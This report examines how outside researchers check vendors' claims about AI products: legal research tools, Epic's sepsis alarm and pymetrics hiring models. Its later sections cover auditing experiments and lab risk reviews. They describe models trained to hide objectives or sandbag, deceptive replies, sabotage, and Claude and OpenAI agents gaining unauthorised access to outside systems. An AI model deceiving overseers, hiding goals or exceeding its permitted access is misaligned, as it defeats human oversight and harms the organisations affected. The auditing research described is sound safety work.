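The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or cited a source that didn't support it. Suppose a tool says that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage. The answer is accurate if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the case that established this. It is a hallucination if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, and incomplete if it cites nothing.

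LexisNexis made a narrower promise, that its links lead to real documents. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it named a real case decided by another judge. The link worked, so the answer arguably kept the promise while misleading the reader. LexisNexis later said it was promising hallucination-free links, not perfection.

The table shows the results. The last column, calculated from the others, leaves out incomplete answers.

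| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Ask Practical Law AI, another Thomson Reuters product, often failed to give a complete answer, which is the only reason it seems as safe as Lexis+ AI in the fourth column. Almost half of its complete answers were wrong or wrongly sourced.

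Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more room for mistakes. If Lexis+ AI kept the same error rate per word but wrote answers as long as Westlaw's, its hallucination rate would rise from 17% to about 26%. So length could explain roughly half the gap between the two tools. Westlaw also made more reasoning errors. In one answer, it said that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do.

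Grading involved some judgment. A fourth person, grading only from the written instructions, agreed with the original grade on 85.4% of a sample of 48 answers. The questions were also deliberately hard, and the researchers don't present their rates as estimates for everyday use. But a promise to avoid hallucinations should hold for hard questions too, and grading error could not plausibly account for nearly all of the 17% or 33% rates.

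### The dispute over which product to test

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, didn't include Westlaw's main AI tool. Thomson Reuters had refused the researchers access three times, so they tested Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only the company's own guides and articles for lawyers. The "nearly zero" claim was about the Westlaw tool, so the first version couldn't refute it.

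Thomson Reuters objected that the team had used the wrong product. In Thomson Reuters' *AI on Trial*, a senior manager explained that the company had designed Ask Practical Law AI to decline many of the questions in the study. The company also wanted researchers to set benchmarks and definitions in partnership with the industry, according to LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding that AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024). Thomson Reuters says it gave the researchers access to the Westlaw tool in the days before publication, but the researchers say they received it afterwards.

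LexisNexis used the first version of the Stanford study in its marketing. Its *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* advertised an accuracy rate more than three times that of its competitor's product. Lexis+ AI's accuracy rate was later measured at about one and a half times that of the Westlaw tool, which is the closer rival.

LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reported that, in a late May retest, Thomson Reuters' Westlaw tool hallucinated at nearly twice the rate of Lexis+ AI. Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy on the questions customers typically ask, and that the study included types of question the company rarely or never saw.

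The gap between 90% and 42% may be smaller than it looks. The study didn't count incomplete answers as accurate, and the company didn't say how it treated them. If "accurate" only means free of hallucinations, the study's comparable figure is 67%. Easier questions in the company's test could explain much of the remaining gap, but probably not all of it, because the tools also hallucinated often on general research questions. An outsider would need the company's test questions and grades to settle the matter, and the company's reply didn't include them.

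### Later tests of legal tools

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) appeared in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* and still reported error rates of 17% to 33%. By then LexisNexis had released a second generation of its tool, which the researchers hadn't tested.

Newer evidence doesn't show clearly whether the products have improved. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested features that compare the laws of all 50 US states. It used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, such as whether a state has a particular programme. Westlaw's feature got 58% right and Lexis+ AI's got 64%. Westlaw's found 91% of the laws that existed, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong. Lexis+ AI's "yes" answers were right more often, but it found only 29% of the laws.

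Some of the researchers had helped build a rival tool, which scored 83%. The team then found that the government lawyers who compiled the answer key had missed some laws, and correcting for this raised the rival tool's score to 92%. The team didn't make the same correction for the commercial tools, so 83% is the fair figure to compare with their scores. Westlaw's feature also accepted only 300 characters per question, so the team had to cut most of the background it gave the other tools.

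Vals AI reported much better results in October 2025. In its *VLAIR*, three legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) answered between 78% and 81% of questions accurately, compared with 80% for ChatGPT, excluding questions they failed to answer. All four beat a group of lawyers working without AI on the overall score, which also covered sources and style. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* pointed out that the market leaders were absent, so the results don't show how Westlaw or LexisNexis would have done. The results may also leave out weaker products, because Vals AI tests products only with the vendor's consent and lets vendors withdraw before publication.

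RAG systems that researchers build themselves also still make mistakes. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight of them on European privacy law and a national civil code. Between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one claim that the reference material contradicted or didn't support. (For some systems, the paper reports more answers with contradicted claims than with contradicted or unsupported ones, which its definitions rule out, so the exact figures need caution.)

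These errors still reach the courts. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes a federal case from October 2026 in which someone admitted copying statements from a Westlaw AI tool into court filings without checking them. It also cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. These counts can't show that the tools are getting worse, because more people are using them and courts are looking harder for mistakes.

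### Epic's sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and doctors try to treat it early with antibiotics. Epic, the largest supplier of electronic medical records to US hospitals, offers a model that regularly calculates each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it before outsiders published a thorough test.

Epic told its customers that its sepsis model had an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1.

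*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked this at the University of Michigan's hospital. It compared the model's scores with what happened to patients in 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019, and found an AUC of 0.63. The table shows what would have happened if the hospital had set the alarm to go off at a score of 6, within the range Epic recommended.

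| | Patient developed sepsis | Patient didn't develop sepsis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alarm | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Doctors were already treating many of the cases it caught. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 who hadn't received antibiotics promptly.

When the researchers included scores from up to three hours after sepsis began, the AUC rose to 0.80, which is within the higher range Epic reported. By then doctors have often ordered tests or antibiotics, and a model can score well by using those orders to detect that doctors suspect sepsis, but this is of little use as an early warning. Epic's figures may have been correct for the way it defined the start of sepsis, but customers would probably have thought they measured how well the model predicted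 it.

Epic replied that the researchers had taken a hypothetical approach and hadn't tuned the model to the hospital, which Epic expects customers to do before using it. This was a reasonable criticism of the alarm figures, since another threshold would have changed the balance between missed cases and false alarms. But the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so a different threshold couldn't have closed the gap between 0.63 and 0.76. The study also covered only one hospital system, and the model may have worked better elsewhere.

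According to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* (2022), Epic later adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and made the model less dependent on doctors' antibiotic orders. It also began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own patients' data before using it. A hospital that does this has its own version of the model, so neither Epic's figures nor Michigan's measure how well that version works.

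### Four kinds of evidence about pymetrics

The hiring vendor pymetrics scored applicants on short online games, which measured traits such as willingness to take risks, trust and speed of thought. For each job, at least 50 of the employer's current staff played the games, and pymetrics trained a model to distinguish these employees from random people in its database. Applicants then played 12 or 16 games, and the model gave each applicant a score from 0 to 1. In its standard analysis, pymetrics counted a score above 0.5 as "recommend" and a lower one as "do not recommend".

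The pymetrics website, which Raghavan and colleagues analysed in 2019, described how the company tested and adjusted its models for bias but gave no client's results. In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues reported an audit they did inside the company, which paid for it. They inspected seven models and found that pymetrics did constrain them during training to avoid adverse impact, meaning a gap in selection rates large enough to prompt scrutiny under US employment guidelines. This supported the website's description of the process, but an audit of models before use can't show how real applicants will fare, because a model that passes on the test data might still fail with the people who apply for a particular job.

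Lewis Baker and Frida Polli, who co-wrote the audit, also worked on the company's own study, *AI for hiring in context* (Kassir and colleagues, 2023). The study compared how often pymetrics recommended people from different demographic groups and found no difference that would prompt scrutiny. It used real applications but combined them across all jobs and employers.

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, then obtained the records behind such totals. They analysed 4,197,168 applications that 3,372,132 people had made to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. When they combined all the positions, their result was much the same as the company's. The software recommended 58.3% of White applicants, the group with the highest rate, and 52.5% of Black applicants, which gives an impact ratio of 0.90, above the 0.8 threshold.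 But when they looked at positions separately, 10.62% of the positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants.

### Passing overall and failing in particular jobs

Two imaginary jobs show how both results can be true:

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Job A | 40 of 100 (40%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 0.67 |
| Job B | 170 of 300 (56.7%) | 174 of 300 (58%) | 0.98 |
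| Both jobs | 210 of 400 (52.5%) | 234 of 400 (58.5%) | 0.90 |

Job A fails the four-fifths rule by a wide margin. But job B has three times as many applicants and almost no gap, so the combined ratio is well above 0.8.

The ratio for a single job can also fall below 0.8 by chance, especially with few applicants. Bommasani and colleagues therefore required the gap to be statistically significant as well, using this test:

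z = difference in selection rates ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p is the selection rate for both groups together, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each group. The gap counts as significant if z is at least 1.96. In job A, the gap is 0.2, p is 0.5 and each group has 100 applicants, so z is 0.2 ÷ 0.071, or 2.8. Job A therefore shows adverse impact. In job B, z is only 0.3, so the gap is not significant.

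The researchers tested hundreds of positions, so some would have passed the significance test by chance. They applied a correction that aims to keep false alarms to at most 5% of flagged positions. They also left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. The 10.62% is therefore 82 of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, not of all 1,746. Without the correction, 136 positions would have been flagged, or 17.6%.

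| Group | Recommended, all jobs | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asian | 53.3% | 47 of 883 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 82 of 772 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 6 of 748 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 4 of 877 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

Counting positions understates the problem, as the last column shows. Only about a tenth of positions had adverse impact against Black applicants, but those positions received a quarter of Black applicants' applications. If the software had recommended Black applicants for those jobs as often as it recommended the most successful group, it would have made 11,513 more recommendations. That is an average gap of 29 percentage points across the 39,986 applications. For Asian applicants, the shortfall was 29,320 recommendations. Black women were affected most widely,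 with 43.8% of their applications going to positions that had adverse impact against them. Sex alone made much less difference, with adverse impact against women in 17 positions and against men in one.

Grouping similar jobs also hid most of the adverse impact. Across management jobs, for example, the impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.87, but about 15% of the individual positions showed adverse impact.

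The company's total was correct, but an employer needs to know the result for each job. US guidelines apply the four-fifths rule to each job separately, because fair treatment of applicants for one job doesn't help applicants for another. An employer that relied on the vendor's overall figure could be using one of the 82 models that failed. New York City's hiring law may encourage this mistake. It lets vendors pool data from several employers for a bias audit, and Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's worked example seems to merge all the positions. A vendor could therefore publish an audit with a ratio of 0.90 and comply with the law, even if some of its models had much lower ratios.

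### Rejection by every employer

The records also allowed the researchers to follow the same applicant from one employer to another, which no employer could do alone. Among people who applied for four positions, the software rejected 10% for all four. If each position had independently rejected applicants at the average rate of 41.8%, about 3% would have had four rejections. The excess was still far too large to be chance when the researchers used each position's own rejection rate.

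The likely reason is that pymetrics kept people's game results for 330 days and reused them, so someone who played badly once could be judged on those results in every application during that time. Employers also shared 42 of the models, and an applicant to two employers that used the same model got exactly the same score from both.

The abstract highlights that 4% of people who applied for ten positions were rejected for all of them. This figure is less secure because only 522 people applied for exactly ten, and 4% of them is about 21 people. When the team ran 939 applicants through 495 models in a simulation, every applicant was recommended by at least 52 models. Some people were simply applying for jobs whose models all rated their play poorly.

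### What the application records leave open

About 60% of applicants didn't report their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect this to make their totals too low, since they couldn't count affected applicants who left the question blank or positions with too few answers. They are probably right about the number of people affected, but the selection rates could be too high or too low if people who report their race play the games differently from people who don't.

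The data end in December 2022, a few months after another company acquired pymetrics, so they don't show how the current pymetrics models behave. Many of the applicants also lived outside the US, and a position in London that fails the four-fifths rule may not raise the same legal questions as one in New York.

The researchers didn't know which applicants the employers hired. They treated "do not recommend" as a rejection, which is plausible when positions get an average of 2,404 applications each, but some employers divided the scores into three or five levels instead of two. They also couldn't tell whether the games predicted job performance, so an employer whose model showed adverse impact might still have a legal defence.

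The study was more independent than the audit pymetrics had paid for. Its data agreement gave the company 30 days to review a draft and remove confidential information, but no power to block the findings. The team could not share the data and had to delete it within a day of the agreement ending. Their access ended in December 2025, six months before publication, so another team checking the results would have to request the records from the company.

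pymetrics allowed more outside research than its competitors, so the public knows more about its failures than about theirs. Few other vendors would agree to such research. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage other companies from sharing data, and suggest that legislators consider making access compulsory.

### What the public documents lacked

Each claim became testable only when someone obtained evidence that the vendor hadn't published:

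| Claim | What outsiders needed | Who could provide it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal tools avoid hallucinations | Access to the right product, and experts to read the cited cases | The vendor, or a paying customer |
| The sepsis model has an AUC of 0.76–0.83 | Scores, times and diagnoses for the same patients | Any hospital using the model |
| Hiring models pass the four-fifths rule | Results by job and race | The vendor, or each employer for its own jobs |

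Michigan's researchers were in the strongest position because their hospital already had the scores and the patients' records, so they didn't need Epic to agree to a study. The legal researchers needed only a login, but Thomson Reuters could delay them by refusing to provide one. An employer could have checked its own pymetrics model, but only the vendor had the records to compare hundreds of jobs.

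US regulators can act on an accuracy claim without measuring the product, because consumer law requires companies to have evidence for factual claims when they make them. The Federal Trade Commission has used this rule against several AI vendors. In 2024 it accused DoNotPay, which sold "the world's first robot lawyer", of never testing whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. Later that year it accused IntelliVision of lacking evidence that its facial recognition software was free of racial and gender bias. In 2025 it took action against Workado, which advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, although independent testing had put its accuracy on general text at 53%. All three settled and accepted orders that prohibit such claims without reliable evidence. Because these cases concerned claims with little or no support, it would be harder to bring one against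 a vendor like pymetrics, whose overall figures were correct.

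## Experiments on how much access an audit needs

The researchers who checked vendors' claims about legal tools, sepsis alarms and hiring software mostly needed records of what the systems had done, not the models' weights. Other problems, such as bad behavior that appears only in rare situations, may be harder to find from outputs. Researchers measure how much access to a model's internals helps by planting a known problem in the model and seeing which auditors find it.

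### The dispute over black-box audits

The draft AI Act that the EU was considering in 2021 would have let authorities demand the source code of high-risk systems. An industry letter, ZPP's *Joint Letter on AI Proposal* (2021), called the requirement disproportionate as drafted. Google went further, telling the EU that there would "always be better methods" of verifying a system's performance than direct access to source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues quote this claim and call it unsubstantiated.

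"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" argues that auditors need to do more than send prompts and read the outputs, partly because they can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. Suppose someone has tampered with a model's training data so that it misbehaves whenever a prompt contains one particular phrase. An auditor who doesn't know the phrase could send a million prompts without finding the problem. An auditor with the weights can calculate which changes to a prompt push the model towards the bad behaviour, which makes the search much more efficient. A company that knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

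Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might tailor its answers to users' politics. An auditor who sees only the outputs can only collect examples in which it doesn't. Showing that the model's activations contain no trace of whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal would be much stronger evidence that the chatbot doesn't tailor its answers.

Google could be right that outputs reveal more about performance than source code does, and Casper and colleagues could also be right that weights reveal more than outputs alone, because a neural network's source code mostly describes how the developer produced the weights. Outsiders can also get some of the benefit of white-box access without having it. Several of the most effective attacks on the closed models GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from searches on open models, whose weights anyone can download. EU officials haven't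 accepted Google's view. According to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, the access the Commission could demand to a general-purpose model may include source code and weights as well as APIs.

Casper and colleagues surveyed existing techniques. They didn't measure how much more an auditor finds with each kind of access.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

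In 2025, Anthropic ran an early test of this, which it called an auditing game. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* describes how the company trained a version of Claude to please reward models, the automated graders used in training, at the expense of what people wanted. The researchers taught it about 52 invented biases in these graders, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to hide this objective when asked about it.

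Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three that had the model's weights and samples of its training data found the objective. The fourth had only API access and did not find it.

This result is suggestive, but it comes from only four teams. If access made no difference and one team was going to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the API team. The successful teams also had both weights and training data, so we can't tell which of the two mattered. One technique worked without looking inside the model. Researchers made the model write the user's next message, which sometimes revealed the objective because the model had learned to keep it secret only in its role as the assistant. An auditor needs control over the prompt's format to do this, which a chatbot's website doesn't offer.

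An AI auditor can repeat such an investigation hundreds of times, and *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reused Anthropic's game for this purpose. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger test, *AuditBench*, from 56 models. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a geopolitical loyalty, and was further trained not to confess it. Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any was right.

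| Tools | Type of access | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary chat | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that writes varied texts for the model to continue | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that gets the model to write users' messages | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus changes to the activations meant to make the model more honest | White-box | 22.3% |

The best tools were black-box ones, but white-box tools helped with some models. The five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confessing. *How to train your model organism* (2026), which audited 163 models, also found mixed effects. All three of its white-box tools helped to find planted racial biases, but one made age biases harder to find.

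Sheshadri and colleagues found that their AI auditor, Haiku, sometimes underused a tool or couldn't separate useful evidence from noise, although in principle extra access can't hurt because an auditor can ignore it. Their results therefore reflect Haiku's skill as well as the value of access, and a better auditor might gain more from the same white-box tools.

### Measuring three resources together

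An auditor who can't get more access might be able to make up for it with more queries or more computing power. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested this by varying all three together. They used the following method:

1. Choose something for an auditor to find, in models where the researchers already know the answer.
2. Train a probe, a small neural network that acts as the auditor. It receives whatever an auditor with a certain level of access would see, and estimates the answer.
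3. Train a separate probe for each combination of access, number of queries and computing power. Computing power here means the size of the probe, counted in parameters.
4. Score each probe on cases that it didn't see in training.
5. Draw curves through the combinations that score equally well, like the contour lines on a map.

The curves show how much of one resource can replace another. For example, if 1,000 queries without internal access gave the same score as 100 queries with access to one hidden layer, both combinations would lie on the same curve, and access to the layer would replace 900 queries.

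The researchers ran each combination 64 times with different random choices. Their curves show the best of the 64 scores, so they somewhat overstate how well the probes typically perform, but the paper also reports averages. A different auditing method might do better than any of these probes with the same resources, though.

### Fairness gaps

For the first task, the researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers that made yes-or-no predictions from five inputs, one of which was group membership. The fairness gap is the difference between the two groups' average predictions. A model that predicts yes for 60% of one group and 45% of the other has a gap of 0.15. The probe estimated the gap from between four and 100 queries and the model's answers to them.

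More queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, except with the smallest probes. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

Access to the model's internals adds little because the gap between groups is defined entirely by the outputs. The auditor's main problem is that a small sample gives an imprecise average. If half of all answers are yes, an estimate of the gap is typically off by about 0.10 with 50 queries per group and about 0.05 with 200. Hidden layers can help a little, for example by showing which answers were close calls, but they can't replace a larger sample.

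The result for computing power is less likely to hold elsewhere. A human auditor would subtract one average from the other, which takes almost no computing power. The probe had to learn to do something similar from as many as 5,450 numbers, and the smallest probes had layers only one neuron wide.

Real audits of hiring software fit the main finding, since the pymetrics application records showed adverse impact without anyone studying the models' hidden layers. But the auditor in the experiment had unlimited inputs, each already labeled by group. Researchers studying real applicants need to know their race, which most of the pymetrics applicants hadn't reported.

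### Checking whether a response is genuine

A regulator might ask a lender how its model treats a particular applicant, and the lender might send back the model's answer for someone else. In the second task, the probe had to detect this kind of substitution in 1,500 small classifiers. To make detection difficult, the researchers chose a substitute that resembled the real input but got the opposite prediction with similar confidence.

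They measured success by AUROC, the same measure as the AUC used for Epic's sepsis alarm. Here, AUROC is the chance that the probe rates a random fake response as more suspicious than a random genuine one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

When the probe received only the prediction, its AUROC was about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries, because a "yes" for one applicant looks the same as a "yes" for another. On average, access to the model's raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08, the hidden layer closest to the output by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the layer closest to the input by 0.05, bringing it to about 0.69. The layer closest to the input probably helps because it keeps details of the input that later layers discard, so the probe can detect when they don't match the applicant in the query. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and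 larger probes rarely helped.

The access an auditor needs also depends on how carefully the company cheats. In an earlier version, the researchers didn't match the substitute's confidence, and the model was usually unsure about the inputs they picked. The raw score alone was then enough for nearly perfect detection. A more determined company could fake the hidden layers too. Goyal and colleagues expect this to be harder but didn't test it.

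The experiment also left out some ways to catch cheating without internal access. An auditor could send the same query from an ordinary customer's account and compare the answers, or demand a cryptographic proof like those FlashProve produces.

### Detecting lies

The third task used four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters: Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen. Users asked whether simple statements were true, and the models had hidden instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive. When instructed to deceive a user about whether Bishkek is a city, Llama replied that it was a traditional Kyrgyz dish. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the instructions, and classified the reply as a lie or not.

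The table shows the average AUROC across the four models for the largest probes. A transcript is one question and its reply, and each row includes the information in the rows above.

| What the probe saw | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reply text | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Six hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

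With one hidden layer, 100 transcripts gave a score of 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 from 3,000 transcripts without any hidden layers. The extra transcripts made up for the missing layer only on Mistral. Adding more layers helped little, and a probe 25 times larger raised the score by at most 0.035.

Outsiders often couldn't expect to reach the 0.90 score, because it relies on word probabilities, which many companies restrict or don't provide. With only the text, the score was 0.86.

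All these scores are for the kind of lie the probe was trained on. The researchers then tested it on three other kinds. In one, a user announced harmful intentions and the model falsely denied knowing the answer to a question. In another, the model gave such a user the wrong option on a multiple-choice question. In the third, the model misdescribed its own character, for example by claiming to be selfish. With all the data and all the layers, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67.

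If the scores of lies and honest replies followed bell curves of equal width, the drop in AUROC from 0.98 to 0.67 would cut the share of lies a probe could catch from about 72% to about 4%, with 1% of honest replies wrongly flagged in both cases.

On Llama, the probe scored 0.81 for lies about character, 0.56 for false denials and 0.49 for wrong options, which is no better than guessing. It had done better on wrong options, at 0.57, with only the text and word probabilities. On Qwen, it scored 0.87 for false denials, but this fell to 0.62 when the researchers included only replies that denied knowledge, honestly or falsely, because much of its apparent success had come from telling a denial from a "yes".

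One likely reason for the drop is that the probe had partly learned to detect the instruction to lie. The probe was not given the hidden instructions, but the model was processing them when the researchers recorded its hidden layers. Consistent with this, the drop on Llama was smallest for lies about character, where the instructions could also tell the model to lie.

### From small models to frontier systems

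The fairness result should carry over best to frontier models, because it follows from the definition of the gap between two groups. An auditor needs enough queries to measure that gap, whatever the model's size. Choosing realistic prompts is harder for a chatbot than for a classifier with five inputs, but access to hidden layers doesn't solve that problem.

Researchers can infer little about chatbots from the 0.69 for fake responses. A yes-or-no answer fits any applicant, but an auditor could usually tell from the text if a chatbot's reply was to a different question. A company that wanted to mislead an auditor would more plausibly use a better-behaved model to answer the auditor's actual questions, which the experiment didn't test.

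For lies, 0.67 is a better guide than 0.98 to how well a similar probe would do in an audit of a frontier model. An auditor doesn't know what form the model's deception will take, and won't have thousands of labelled examples of its real lies to train a probe on. A model that deceives people for reasons of its own may also differ internally from one that follows an instruction to say something false. The result could be even lower than 0.67, though a better probe might score higher.

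The auditing games use larger models and more realistic behaviour, but the researchers still choose which problems to plant. The games also give only rough evidence of how often auditors succeed. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) studied models that deliberately do badly on tests. It says that its sample of ten models and one team of auditors is too small to estimate detection rates.

Goyal and colleagues didn't vary staff time, which also matters. When Anthropic tested its own pre-release audit on three models trained to commit sabotage, the automated auditor caught only one. A person found the other two by reading the conversations the auditor had rated most concerning.

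Goyal and colleagues recommend that rules specify access, data and computing power together for each type of audit. This would complicate proposals that tie levels of assurance mainly to levels of access. Even for a single type of audit, the access needed can vary between models. With 3,000 transcripts and a small probe, detecting lies from the text alone reached an AUROC of 0.91 for Gemma but only 0.78 for Mistral. A rule based on tests of Gemma could therefore give auditors of Mistral too little access.

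## Public lab reports compared with evidence seen inside

METR, the evaluator that ran the trials with programmers, saw unpublished evidence at two frontier labs in 2026. At Anthropic, it reviewed parts of the company's August risk report and measured how fast the company's research was speeding up. At OpenAI, it investigated how the company's agents behaved when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Both labs had already published their own accounts, so comparing those with METR's findings can show what a careful reader would have missed.

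| | Misalignment review | Research acceleration | Hugging Face break-in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lab | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Published | October 20 | November 5 | August 26 |
| Evidence | Internal version of the risk report | Private risk report, internal data, about 15 staff interviews | Agents' transcripts and messages |
| People and time | Three reviewers, "relatively lightweight" | Equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff for 11 weeks | Three researchers for six days |
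| What the lab cut | Nothing from the review's text | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | Little that mattered, apart from cuts METR pointed out |

The acceleration work took roughly 140 person-days, while the OpenAI team had at most 18 on the premises.

### The reasons for a low rating

Anthropic published its risk report on August 14, covering the period to July 15, and raised its rating of the catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The public version included much that a marketing department would have left out. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed an eleven-month lapse in its safeguards against biological weapons. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi identified other problems disclosed in the public text, including a case of unmonitored agents with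 access to sensitive resources.

The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. Another is that they are very unlikely to have a severe, unknown misalignment that affects everything they do. Anthropic also argues that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the kinds of misalignment it knows about, and describes its internal monitoring in an appendix. A reader could reasonably conclude that weak capabilities, good training and good monitoring each substantially lowered the risk.

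For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) read only the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on the alignment training or the safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

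A low risk rating that depends on weak capabilities may not hold for the next model. As an invented example, suppose that a catastrophe requires a model to have harmful goals (a 10% chance), to be capable of acting on them unnoticed (1%), and to get past the safeguards (50%). The overall chance is 0.05%. If the next model has a 50% chance of being capable enough and nothing else changes, the overall chance rises to 2.5%, which is 50 times as high.

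After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public report, the reviewers also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the review can't tell how much weaker. The monitoring might miss one rare trick or a whole class of activity.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut any part of it. It cut nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during publication. Readers may still have seen less evidence than the reviewers did, because an evaluator can avoid redactions by not describing confidential evidence.

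The review also shares a weakness with all documentation analysis. The reviewers read a fuller document than the public did, but Anthropic wrote both, so both would omit anything the company had overlooked.

Labs can overlook incidents in their own records. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, the company noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious. Preparing the transcripts for METR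 led Anthropic to correct its public count before METR had written anything.

### How close Anthropic was to a factor of two

Anthropic's risk reports also cover the danger that AI will automate research and development, including AI research. In May, METR (2026) reviewed this section of the February report, in which Anthropic called the risk very low. Anthropic based this partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's sample size and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

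METR agreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's report, but would probably have disagreed if it had only had the report to go on. It agreed because of evidence from elsewhere, such as its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

By August the margin was much smaller. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic publicly said Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code the company added to its products, and that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

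*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with the private one. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate of the speed-up at just below two times and thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times.

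The public statement that the factor was "less than two" would be true if it were 1.97, but also if it were 1.2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The difference matters because Anthropic appears to have set its early-warning threshold at two, to signal a growing risk before it becomes severe. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

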